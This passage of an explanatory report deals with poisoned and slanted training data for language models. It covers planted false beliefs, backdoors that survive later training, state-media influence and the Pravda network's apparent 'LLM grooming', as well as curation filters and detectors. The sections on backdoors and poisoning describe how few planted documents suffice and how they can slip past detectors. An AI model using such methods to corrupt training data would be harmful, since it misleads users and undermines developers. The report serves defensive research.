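To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately:

| Number in the training passages | Wording | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
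|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged arson | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges over alleged arson | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

Each row covers only 12 answers, but models clearly learned the false story from the wording even when the number was correct. A curator who checked only the figures would have kept the passages with 24 arrests for arson, and models trained on those passages repeated the false claim in more than half of their answers.

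Models trained on false posts repeated the false number less often as training went on, but decisions based on their replies didn't improve. The researchers asked the models how many people had been charged and checked whether the reply exceeded 50 or 100. Partway through training, the models gave the false number, 183, in 22 of 48 replies, and by the end in only three. Wrong decisions nevertheless rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. The models still treated the number as large, with most of the early replies of 183 changing to 133, which also exceeds both limits. The false posts didn't cause all of the wrong decisions, since models trained on neutral text also ended with 68.

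Giving the models correct information in the prompt helped more. With four prompts that explained the legal categories, none of the 12 answers contained the arrest claim, although three still gave a wrong number. All of this evidence comes from one small model and one set of claims.

### Whether later training removes planted beliefs

After pretraining, developers train commercial models on example conversations and then on preferences between answers. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this later training removes the effects of poisoned data. They pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then applied both kinds of later training. The attacks that made models produce gibberish, reveal their prompts or repeat false claims still had measurable effects. One model still answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California, and gave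 wrong areas for both. Only the backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not persist.

Zhang and colleagues used far more poisoned text to plant false beliefs than Souly and colleagues used to plant backdoors. It made up 0.1% of the training data, or 100 million tokens, which is more than 200 times the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor also persisted at a hundredth of that amount, but they don't report the same for false beliefs.

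General training plausibly leaves a planted belief intact, because conversations about recipes and spreadsheets don't contradict what a model has learned about Texas. *Misinformation Without Triggers* tested this by training poisoned Qwen models on more text that never mentioned the affected countries. The number of prompts they answered with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Backdoors may be less durable. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean training slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had introduced it. They didn't test whether any of their backdoors survive realistic later training.

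Training on true statements about the same facts works much better on direct questions, but its effect on the game depended on the earlier training text. In one experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, false statements had replaced every true statement about the affected countries. After training on the true statements, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but picked the right card on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models that had never trained on the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same training.

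The poisoned models had lost the ability to answer the game's questions, and responded "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. The researchers don't know why. The models had not gone back to the false capitals, which they picked on only 25 of 825 boards.

In the other experiment, the models had read the true statements alongside the false ones. Correction raised their preference for the true capital to 98.8% and lowered game accuracy from 88.8% to 82.7%, so they kept most of their ability to play. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so the true statements in the original corpus may not be what protected the models. In several tests with other models, even the copies never trained on false statements lost the ability to play after correction, so those results can't be attributed to poisoning.

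A developer who has a clean copy of the model can also try replacing some of the poisoned model's activations with the clean copy's while the poisoned model answers. In *Layer of Truth*, this restored the preference for the correct answer in at most 56.8% of cases, and it worked best in the later layers of the network. Restoring that preference becomes harder as the false preference grows stronger, and the developer could instead go back to using the clean copy.

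### Finding traces of false training inside a model

A developer who suspects poisoning but doesn't know its subject will learn little by asking the model direct questions. Truth probes may not help either, since Slocum and colleagues found that they often classify an implanted claim as true. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of what a model was trained on rather than which claims it treats as true.

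Their method compares a model before and after fine-tuning:

1. Run both versions on the opening words of 10,000 unrelated web texts and record their activations.
2. Average the difference between the two versions. If the fine-tuning documents were all about baking, the later version leans slightly towards baking even when it reads about something else.
3. Translate this difference into the words most closely associated with it, or exaggerate it while the model writes. A model trained on false baking advice then brings cakes and recipes into answers to unrelated requests.

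The researchers gave these activation results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and let it ask each version five questions. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false facts. An agent without the activation results identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results earned a high grade for specific details on only 30% of the models.

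Identifying the subject of the training data doesn't show that the data was false, because a model fine-tuned on accurate recipes would presumably also lean towards baking. But the method does give an investigator a place to start.

This method depends on the fine-tuning text having a single subject. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary web text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding one ordinary document for every ten was enough to remove the trace, although the model also learned the false facts less well. Planted documents make up a far smaller share of a pretraining corpus than of any of these mixtures, so the method would probably miss them.

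*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test for methods that look for backdoors. It contains roughly 800 backdoored models, which vary in size, type of trigger and amount of poisoned data. The defender can examine a model's parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model for comparison, and can't be sure the model is poisoned. The task is to recover the trigger, so the benchmark doesn't cover false beliefs, which have no trigger.

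Developers who keep their corpus have an advantage over the defenders in that test. As Anthropic points out, an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the trained model. If a doctor reports a dangerous answer about a drug, the developer can search the corpus for pages containing the same claim, check whether they share an origin, and remove them before training the next model.

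## Slanted text that may contain no false statement

A developer who searches a corpus for planted pages needs a false claim to search for, and slanted text may not contain one. Suppose a river floods a district. A provincial newspaper reports that the governor arrived within a day, that engineers reopened the main bridge in nine days, and that the province has since built 40 schools. All of this is true, so a fact-checker who goes through the article line by line will find nothing to correct. But the article leaves out that the flood wall failed after the governor's office cancelled an inspection, and that 60 people drowned.

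A model trained on the paper will still learn its slant. Suppose the full record holds 20 facts that favor the governor and 20 that count against him, and the paper reports 18 of the favorable facts and two of the unfavorable ones. Fact-checking and Knowledge-Based Trust would both give the paper 100%, but the model learns that 90% of what follows the governor's name is favorable.

### State media in a Chinese corpus

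Governments that control the press can produce this kind of slant across a whole language. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six studies of how far the slant reaches language models. Five of them concern China, where the state scripts some news articles and selects others for wide distribution. The researchers call these articles state-coordinated media.

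They first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus built from web pages, for documents that shared runs of five words with known state-coordinated articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, roughly 41 times the figure for Chinese-language Wikipedia. The share was higher among documents that named political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the name.

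Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news domains. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, attributes the rest in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) to phrasing that passes through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages until it looks like part of the general background. Shared wording doesn't prove that a page copied the state's version, since a blogger and a newspaper may both have quoted the same speech, but in either case the official wording enters the corpus under someone else's name.

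An open corpus can't show what commercial developers train on, because they could have found and removed this material. The second study therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of them word for word, at least as often as phrases from ordinary web text. This suggests the text was probably in their training data, but the test can't show how much of it they were trained on or whether it affected their answers to political questions.

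### What more state media did to Llama 2

The third study tested the effect directly by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, on state-coordinated articles. The researchers then compared its answers to questions about Chinese politics with those of the original model. After training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave the more favourable answer nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. If the training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. Other Chinese text had less effect, so the shift didn't come simply from training on more Chinese.

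*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for Good Authority, gives an example in which researchers asked the original and retrained models in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model's answer was that it is, with power concentrated in the central government. The retrained model's answer was that it is not, because China's socialist system is a form of democracy. A fact-checker would have trouble marking the second answer as false, since that depends on what counts as a democracy.

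The effect also carried over into other languages. It was strongest in those whose writing systems are similar to Chinese and share tokens with it, and weaker in English.

The same article warns that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. The experiment establishes the direction of the effect, but 6,400 articles is a poor guide to how much state media it takes to shift a commercial model, because in a real corpus those articles would be scattered among a vast amount of other text.

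### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, their answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth and fifth studies found that they were. Nine annotators, who didn't know which answer came from which language, judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern with questions that users had put to chatbots and posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. The gap was larger in bigger models, and it also appeared for Russia and North Korea.

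The last study covered 37 countries, each the main country where its language is spoken. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the local language were more favourable to those in power than their answers in English. Where the press was very free, answers in the two languages differed little, and in some cases the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared, companies had essentially retired the models it tested. The researchers therefore reran their analyses on current models. They found the same relationship between press freedom and favourable answers with GPT-5.5 across 38 countries.

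They acknowledge that the comparison between countries is only a correlation and that none of the six studies could prove the claim by itself. They also acknowledge that the link from censorship to a commercial model's answers remains an inference, because the companies don't publish their training data.

Other causes could produce at least part of the gap. Many people who write in Chinese may sincerely approve of their government. A model may infer where the user lives from the language of a question, and slant its answer towards what it predicts that user wants. Developers may put less effort into later training in some languages. English text has its own slants, so an English answer isn't a neutral standard for comparison. Some of the countries with the least press freedom have languages with little text online, and a model may default to bland official phrases in those languages. The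 Llama 2 experiment shows that state media can cause such a gap, but it doesn't rule out these other causes in commercial models.

A model's slant is also hard to predict from the community it serves. In *Friend or Foe*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open models fine-tuned from the same base for different language communities. They asked the models about ten disputed claims from the war in Ukraine, in Ukrainian, Russian and English. When they asked in Russian, the model tuned for Ukrainians resisted Russian disinformation least, and the one tuned for Russian speakers rejected it most firmly. Four models are too few to explain this, but a curator shouldn't assume that text from one side of a conflict produces a model that takes that side.

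### Text that a blocklist misses

The simplest defence against state media is to exclude its websites. In CulturaX, blocking every known government and news domain would have left 88% of the matching documents, or about 2.7 million, in the dataset. It would also have removed any independent newspapers among those domains.

Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026, *TildeOpen LLM*) ran into this problem while building an open model for 34 European languages. They blocked web domains linked to propaganda, including sites that Latvia's media regulator restricts, but still found strongly anti-Ukrainian material in the remaining Russian text. They then sorted the Russian documents statistically into 200 clusters by vocabulary and dropped the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents. This must also have removed honest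 Russian writing about the war, because filtering by topic drops an exiled reporter's article along with a state broadcaster's.

Waight and colleagues matched the text of articles, which finds reposts that a list of domains can't. Copy detection similarly links bookstores through the errors they share. But the curator first needs a collection of state-coordinated articles to match against, and the search would miss a thorough paraphrase.

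Copies that pass the filter lose their source a second time when a model is trained on them. A reader of a state newspaper can see its name at the top of the page and allow for its slant. Stewart points out that a chatbot's user gets the same message as the commentary of a knowledgeable assistant, with no sign of whose interests shaped it.

### Text that censorship prevented

Censorship also slants a corpus by keeping criticism out of it, and no filter can correct that. Suppose a country's writers, if uncensored, would publish 600 favourable pages about its leader and 400 critical ones, but censors prevent 380 of the critical pages, leaving only 20.

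| | Favourable pages | Critical pages | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without censorship | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| With censorship | 600 | 20 | 97% |
| With censorship, after removing 200 state-scripted pages | 400 | 20 | 95% |

Even removing every scripted article would hardly change the result, because most of the remaining pages are also favourable. To get back to 60% favourable by deletion alone, the curator would have to keep only 30 of the favourable pages and train on 50 pages in total. The curator also wouldn't know to aim for 60%, because the corpus has no record of the pages that nobody wrote.

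The alternative is to add text that the censors don't control, such as exile newspapers and foreign reporting. That text is also selective, and much of it will be in other languages. Training on scripted Chinese articles affected Llama 2's English answers less than its Chinese ones, so criticism in other languages would probably offset only part of the slant in local-language answers.

### Russia's Pravda network

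Waight and colleagues have no evidence that governments have tried to influence models, though they expect governments to try. Other researchers believe that one Russian operation has already tried to. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper of that name, consists of more than 200 websites that collect and mass-translate pro-Kremlin material. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. Yet The Decoder reported, based on web traffic estimates, that one of the network's sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

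If few people read the articles, they may be meant for machines. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes this argument and names the suspected tactic "LLM grooming", which means filling the web with propaganda so that language models pick it up in training or through search. This is manipulation, and many of the articles contain plain falsehoods as well as slant.

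NewsGuard tested the idea in March 2025 with 15 false claims that the network had spread. According to the German broadcaster DW, the researchers put each claim to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claims in a third of their responses, gave the correct facts in fewer than half, and declined to answer in the rest.

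A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result. They put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times each from both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported a false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, and the citation supported the falsehood in just four of those.

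Alyukov and colleagues also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its audit's full set of prompts or its rules for scoring answers, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with those that repeated it.

### Grooming or gaps in the available information

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find little but propaganda. Their evidence is that the Pravda citations came from narrow questions. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the 34, and the other 20 came from prompts written to match very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if grooming worked, citations would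 have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

That last step is doubtful. Planted documents should have the most effect where honest pages are few, as in the earlier contrast between the obscure drug and the capital of France, so a successful campaign would leave the same pattern. The researchers concede that someone could target data voids on purpose, but they think it unlikely here because the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject. But a network that publishes this widely will fill some voids even if nobody chose them. The study provides better evidence that such answers are rare than it does about what the network's owners intend.

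McKenzie Sadeghi, who covers foreign influence for NewsGuard, accepts part of this. In Lawfare, she attributes some chatbot errors to propaganda so widespread that it turns up in search results, and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems.

### The latest audits

Later tests also gave widely varying results, mostly because they asked about different things.

| Audit | Systems tested | Questions | Result |
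|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | 15 Pravda claims, each in three wordings | 33% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots | 13 prompts, some broad and some narrow | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, December 2025 | 10 chatbots | 30 prompts on Russian claims | 20% repeated the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, August 2026 | Popular chatbots | 30 questions on Chinese, Iranian and Russian claims | About 75% debunked the claim |
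| GDI, October 2026 | 2 models | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most reassuring of these. The test questions often assumed something false. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot rejected that premise. NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, and counted a failure when the relevant links on the first page gave only false information. Chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

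The Global Disinformation Index (GDI)'s *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked only at the hardest cases, claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had barely covered. GDI put these claims to Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. One was that Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral gave eight different answers to the same question, ranging from an unqualified yes to a statement that there was no evidence.

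GDI's 70% includes answers that repeated a claim but cast doubt on it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all their answers on these claims. These rates are still high, and together with NPR's results they suggest that current chatbots usually handle propaganda well once someone has published a rebuttal, but often don't when nobody has.

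Removing the propaganda sites doesn't add the missing rebuttal. GDI repeated some questions with a list that excluded 191 sites from Claude's search results. Those sites had turned up for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. But Claude agreed with the claim about as often either way, in 10 and 13 of the 34 answers. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the result holds, it is probably because the claim had already reached sites not on the list, as in CulturaX.

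NewsGuard reported much better results for its own filters in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025). A model with both filters repeated none of the false claims in the test. One filter excluded unreliable publishers, as GDI's list did. The other detected known false claims and gave the model NewsGuard's written rebuttals. The test used claims of the kind NewsGuard already tracks, so it doesn't show how the filters would handle a new one. NewsGuard also sells both data sets. It didn't report results for each filter separately, but the rebuttals may well account for most of the improvement.

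### Training or live search

Most of these audits tested chatbots that could search the web, so a false answer might come from the model's training, a page it had just retrieved, or both. For recent claims, search is the more likely source. GDI's researchers asked about Volnoye within weeks of the Russian announcement in July 2026, and Claude referred to reports it had found.

In NewsGuard's regular audits, which cover false claims in the news generally, the average rate at which chatbots repeated such claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Sadeghi attributed the increase to chatbots searching the web where they had once declined to answer, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) also cites both the searching and the drop in refusals. Their effects are hard to separate, because a chatbot that stops refusing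 will make more errors even if its search results are no worse than its memory. In January 2026, the rate for 11 chatbots was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit used only ten claims, so the fall from 35% may not mean much.

Testers have to switch search off to see what models have absorbed in training. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language did this with 60 models. The institute asked 75 questions in English, Estonian and Russian about 14 Russian propaganda narratives, and one of Anthropic's Claude models scored each answer from 1 to 5. Claude models received the highest scores, and Mistral's were in the bottom third. The scoring model might have favoured answers like its own, although disinformation experts had checked its scoring.

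Even this benchmark can't show what the Pravda network has contributed. A low score might come from Russian state television, from sincere supporters of the war, or from later training that did little to correct either. Isolating the network's effect would take an experiment like the one on Llama 2, comparing two copies of a model, only one trained on the network's pages.

The network's content can also enter a corpus indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among the sources of Wikipedia articles, and developers commonly train on Wikipedia. A blocklist that removed every Pravda page would still leave the Wikipedia sentences based on those pages.

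Companies can fairly quickly correct errors that come from search. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for those queries. A claim that a model learned in training remains when search is off, and a developer who finds it may have to retrain the model to remove it.

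## Screening documents before training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so the cheapest time to deal with a false document is before training begins. Developers already discard much of their collected web text at this stage, but most of their filters target duplicates, broken pages and poor writing. These filters can remove false claims only if something they measure correlates with falsehood.

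### From a web crawl to a training mixture

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) describe a whole curation pipeline in *GAPERON*. Their team at the French research institute Inria trained open French-English models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters on two to four trillion tokens.

| Step | What the team did | What the step measures |
|---|---|---|
| Source selection | Took web pages from existing collections, then added academic papers, court rulings, forums, Wikipedia and code | Language and type of source |
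| Rule-based cleaning | Cut the French web text from 5.8 to 3.5 trillion tokens | Statistical signs of a broken or noisy page |
| Removal of near-duplicates | Cut it again to 0.82 trillion tokens | Shared wording |
| Quality classifier | Rated 1.9 of 4.7 trillion English tokens "high", then picked out the top 10% of documents | Resemblance to text that another model rated highly |
| Mixture weights | Drew 70% to 80% of the early training text from the web, and less later | The team's view of how useful each collection is |

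No step in the pipeline checks claims against evidence or filters pages by topic. The team tried to make the classifier predict both the subject and the quality of each page, but the subject predictions were poor.

Removing duplicates comes closest to helping with false claims, because it stops many copies of one text from counting as separate support. The team's tool, MinHash, splits each document into overlapping runs of 13 words. A hash function gives each run an arbitrary number, and the tool records the smallest number in the document. If two documents have a fraction s of their combined runs in common, their smallest numbers match with probability s. The tool does this with 128 hash functions in 16 groups of eight, and treats two documents as near-duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. The probability of that is

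1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁶

This is 95% when s is 0.8, but only 6% when s is 0.5. The tool catches reposts with a new headline but misses light paraphrase. Changing every thirteenth word of an article leaves no run of 13 words intact, so the tool finds nothing in common between the two versions.

A later step can also undo part of the benefit. Removing near-duplicates had cut the English collection by 80%, and its creators suggested repeating each surviving document in proportion to its number of copies, to avoid losing valuable material. Godey and colleagues did so. This makes sense if people mostly copy good pages, but it also restores some of the weight that removing duplicates took from a successful propaganda campaign. In the bookstore data, a vote among the most copied stores did worse than a vote among all of them.

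### What quality classifiers reward

To build their classifier, Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label 500,000 documents as low, medium or high quality. The prompt listed six criteria: accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the labels, which made it practical to score 6.5 billion English documents.

Accuracy is one of the criteria, but it probably has little influence on the final score. Each document gets a single label, so a false page can still score well if it has good grammar and a clear structure. Llama also had to judge accuracy from memory, without reference works. The small classifier then reads only the first 512 tokens of each document, so a false claim further down can't affect the score. The classifier gave the same label as Llama on about 81% of 10,000 test documents and rarely confused low with high,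 but this doesn't show how well either model judges accuracy.

FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of English web pages, uses a classifier based on a prompt for rating a page's educational value and usefulness for teaching schoolchildren, rather than its general quality. A friendly lesson wrongly claiming that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun could therefore outrank a blunt forum post that corrects the error.

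An experiment by Godey and colleagues shows how strongly some classifiers respond to format. They hid 35 exam-style questions with answers among 99,965 ordinary web pages and used four classifiers to rank all the documents. The classifier from the DCLM project placed every question from two of the three exams in the top 5%. It had learned to distinguish synthetic instructions and popular posts from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum from general web text, so it favours a short question followed by a direct answer. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also tended to rank the questions highly, while Gaperon's did not. The team was concerned that models would train on their own test questions, since keeping only the top 5% of documents would make such questions about 20 times as common.

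The same experiment could test for accuracy. A curator could hide pairs of documents that differ only in whether their central claim is true, and compare the ranks the classifier gives them. A classifier that ranks both versions the same doesn't help screen out false claims, even if it improves the model in other ways.

Better benchmark scores don't settle the matter either. Godey and colleagues trained four small models on different selections of English text, and the ones trained on FineWeb-Edu and on Gaperon's top 10% scored highest. But they cite earlier work suggesting that FineWeb-Edu does well largely because it favours the subjects that benchmarks cover. Their own finished models show that a model can write well without scoring well. The 8-billion-parameter version scored only 52% on MMLU, against 65% for Llama 3.1 8B, even though another Llama model, acting as judge, rated its prose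 above that of its rivals on French text. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on almost four times as much text, so the filter may not have caused the gap.

### A detector built from publishers' reputations

Other researchers have trained models specifically to detect unreliable text. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, fine-tuned a model with one billion parameters to give an article a reliability score from 0.1 to 1. They needed more than 140,000 training examples, far too many to fact-check, so they calculated the labels. Each article started with its publisher's score, a weighted average from three organisations that rate news sites:

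0.40 × Media Bias/Fact Check + 0.35 × Ad Fontes Media + 0.25 × NewsGuard

Most of the articles came from reliable publishers, so the researchers made lower-scoring examples by damaging copies in eight ways. They multiplied each score by the share of information that three language models estimated a reader could still recover.

| Damage to the article | Multiplier | New label for an article that started at 0.9 |
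|---|---|---|
| Swapping words for their opposites | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Changing or deleting numbers | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Cutting words down to their stems | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Misspelling common words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Repeating some words | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Swapping words for their opposites or changing numbers makes an article false. Misspelling words leaves its claims unchanged, but the model still learns to give the misspelled article a lower score. A well-written fabricated article gets its publisher's full score. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that giving every BBC article a score of 0.9 ignores the differences between articles.

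These labels also create a shortcut. If BBC articles appeared in both the training and test sets, the model could recognise the BBC's house style, output the BBC's score of 0.9 and get a nearly perfect result without assessing the article. It would then fail on a new website, or on a false story in a normally reliable newspaper. The researchers therefore split the data so that no publisher appeared in both sets.

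This stops the model from memorising individual publishers, but reliable publishers also share a style. They attribute quotations, name their reporters and avoid capital letters mid-sentence. A model can learn this style and use it to judge a publisher it has never encountered, and a forger can imitate it. A stricter test would use true and false articles from the same publisher.

On the test set, the model's scores were off by 0.09 on average. When the researchers sorted articles into low, middle and high bands, the model placed 92% of the low articles, 85% of the middle and 97% of the high in the right band. They also report an overall accuracy of 84%, which can't be correct, because an average can't be lower than all three band figures.

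The better evidence comes from four collections of claims with verdicts on their truth. Without further training, the model correctly classified 71% of the claims in LIAR (short political statements), 75% in FEVER (claims with evidence from Wikipedia), 78% in a PolitiFact set and 82% in a Snopes set. It beat the best alternative by three to six percentage points on each collection, though Chandra and colleagues didn't rerun all the competing systems on the same data. The underlying model is newer than the Snopes collection (2019) and the PolitiFact collection (2022), so its training data may have included some of the verdicts.

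### One false document in a hundred

An accuracy of 82% is too low for cleaning a corpus, because most documents don't need removing. Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 1% of them materially false, and a detector catches 90% of the false ones but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

| | False documents | Sound documents |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 10 million | 990 million |
| Flagged and removed | 9 million | 49.5 million |
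| Left in the corpus | 1 million | 940.5 million |

Only 9 million of the 58.5 million flags are right, or about 15%. In general, if a share π of documents are false, and the detector catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the proportion of correct flags is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

In this example, f would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half the flags to be right. If a detector were 82% accurate on both true and false documents, like TRACE on its best set of claims, only about 4% of its flags would be right.

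Removal still cuts the false share of the corpus from 1% to about 0.1%, but it also discards 5% of the sound text. Many developers would accept that loss if it were spread evenly, but it probably wouldn't be. A detector that has learned the style of reliable newspapers will make more mistakes on village newsletters, patients' forums and English written by people who learned it as adults. A few subjects could lose most of their sound pages even though the average loss is 5%.

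The million false documents that remain are the ones the detector passed, so they are likely to be better written and more plausible than those it caught. Anyone planting documents will try to get them past the detector, and as few as 250 can be enough to create a backdoor.

Checking all 58.5 million flagged documents by hand, at one minute each, would take 975,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 500 people. A second detector with the same error rates would help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If the curator removed only the documents that both flagged, 77% of the removals would be right, though 1.9 million false documents would remain. But two language models that learned from much the same web pages are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

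### Judging new claims by an old corpus

A language model that checks claims from memory compares them with what it learned from its training corpus. A detector trained in the early 1980s would have learned from a medical literature that mostly blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported that a bacterium was involved, the detector would have flagged their papers, which could have corrected it, and passed the mistaken papers that blamed stress and acid.

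Repeated screening makes this worse. If 70 pages repeat an outdated claim, 30 give the newer, correct one, and the detector wrongly removes half of the correct pages, the outdated claim's share rises from 70% to 82%. If the developer trains the next detector on the remaining pages and it again removes half of the correct ones, the share rises to 90%, and after a third round to 95%. Each new detector is trained on data in which a larger share of pages supports the outdated claim, although nobody has produced new evidence for it.

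Gaperon's pipeline already passes judgements on this way, from Llama to the small classifier and then to the new models. Planted falsehoods could spread the same way, since a detector that has learned a false claim will tend to let more copies of it through.

Solving this requires evidence from outside the detector, such as documents it retrieves. A version of TRACE that could retrieve documents explained 8% more of the variation in scores where evidence was sparse. Retrieval helps only if the retrieved pages are newer than the detector's training data and didn't take the claim from the page under review. It also helps to record separately whether a document conflicts with what the detector has learned and whether independent evidence contradicts it. If a document conflicts with what the detector has learned but comes from a source with a good record, a curator could send it to a human expert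 instead of discarding it.

### Filtering by topic

Removing a subject is much easier than removing the false claims about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models with little knowledge of biological weapons by filtering out related text before training. A language model first extracted key terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Any training document containing at least two of the terms went to a small classifier, which checked whether it was about the subject. Nearly 92% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filter used less than 1% of the computation that training needed.

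The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two key terms, which removed 8.4% of the main corpus. To measure what the models had learned, the team used a public test of related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing, so they removed questions that models could answer without reading them. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering didn't lower scores on unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing material during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it.

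Topic filters work for two reasons that don't apply to filtering out false claims. First, a document's vocabulary shows its topic, whereas "the vaccine causes infertility" and "the vaccine does not cause infertility" share nearly all their words. Second, wrongly removing a document does less harm when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a topic, because losing some sound papers on that topic is acceptable. A curator who removes false claims about vaccines wants to keep the true ones.

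Filtering out a topic also gives a model little protection against false claims about it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well. Those passages were accurate, but a model that knows nothing about a subject presumably has even less basis for rejecting a false one. Topic filters therefore suit knowledge that a developer doesn't want a model to have at all, but do little for subjects people will ask it about.

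The team also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biology documents with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in the other, and mixed the altered documents into the last part of training. They found no convincing sign that this worked better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar with biological language, which helped them guess better. They also think that rewriting each document separately produced no consistent false account for a model to learn. That second explanation fits the implanted-belief experiments, where consistent documents worked best.

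### What a model loses without bad examples

Removing all bad text from training data can make a model worse at dealing with such text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. They studied toxicity, meaning abusive or hateful language, not falsehood.

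The models whose training data included 4chan text wrote more toxic text by default, but they were better at recognising toxicity, and developers could reduce their toxic output more easily. The methods included steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the direction associated with toxicity while it writes, and preference training, which rewards the better of two answers. Lower numbers are better throughout the table, and the last column measures how much the treatment harms the model's prediction of ordinary text.

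| Training text | Later treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean only | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
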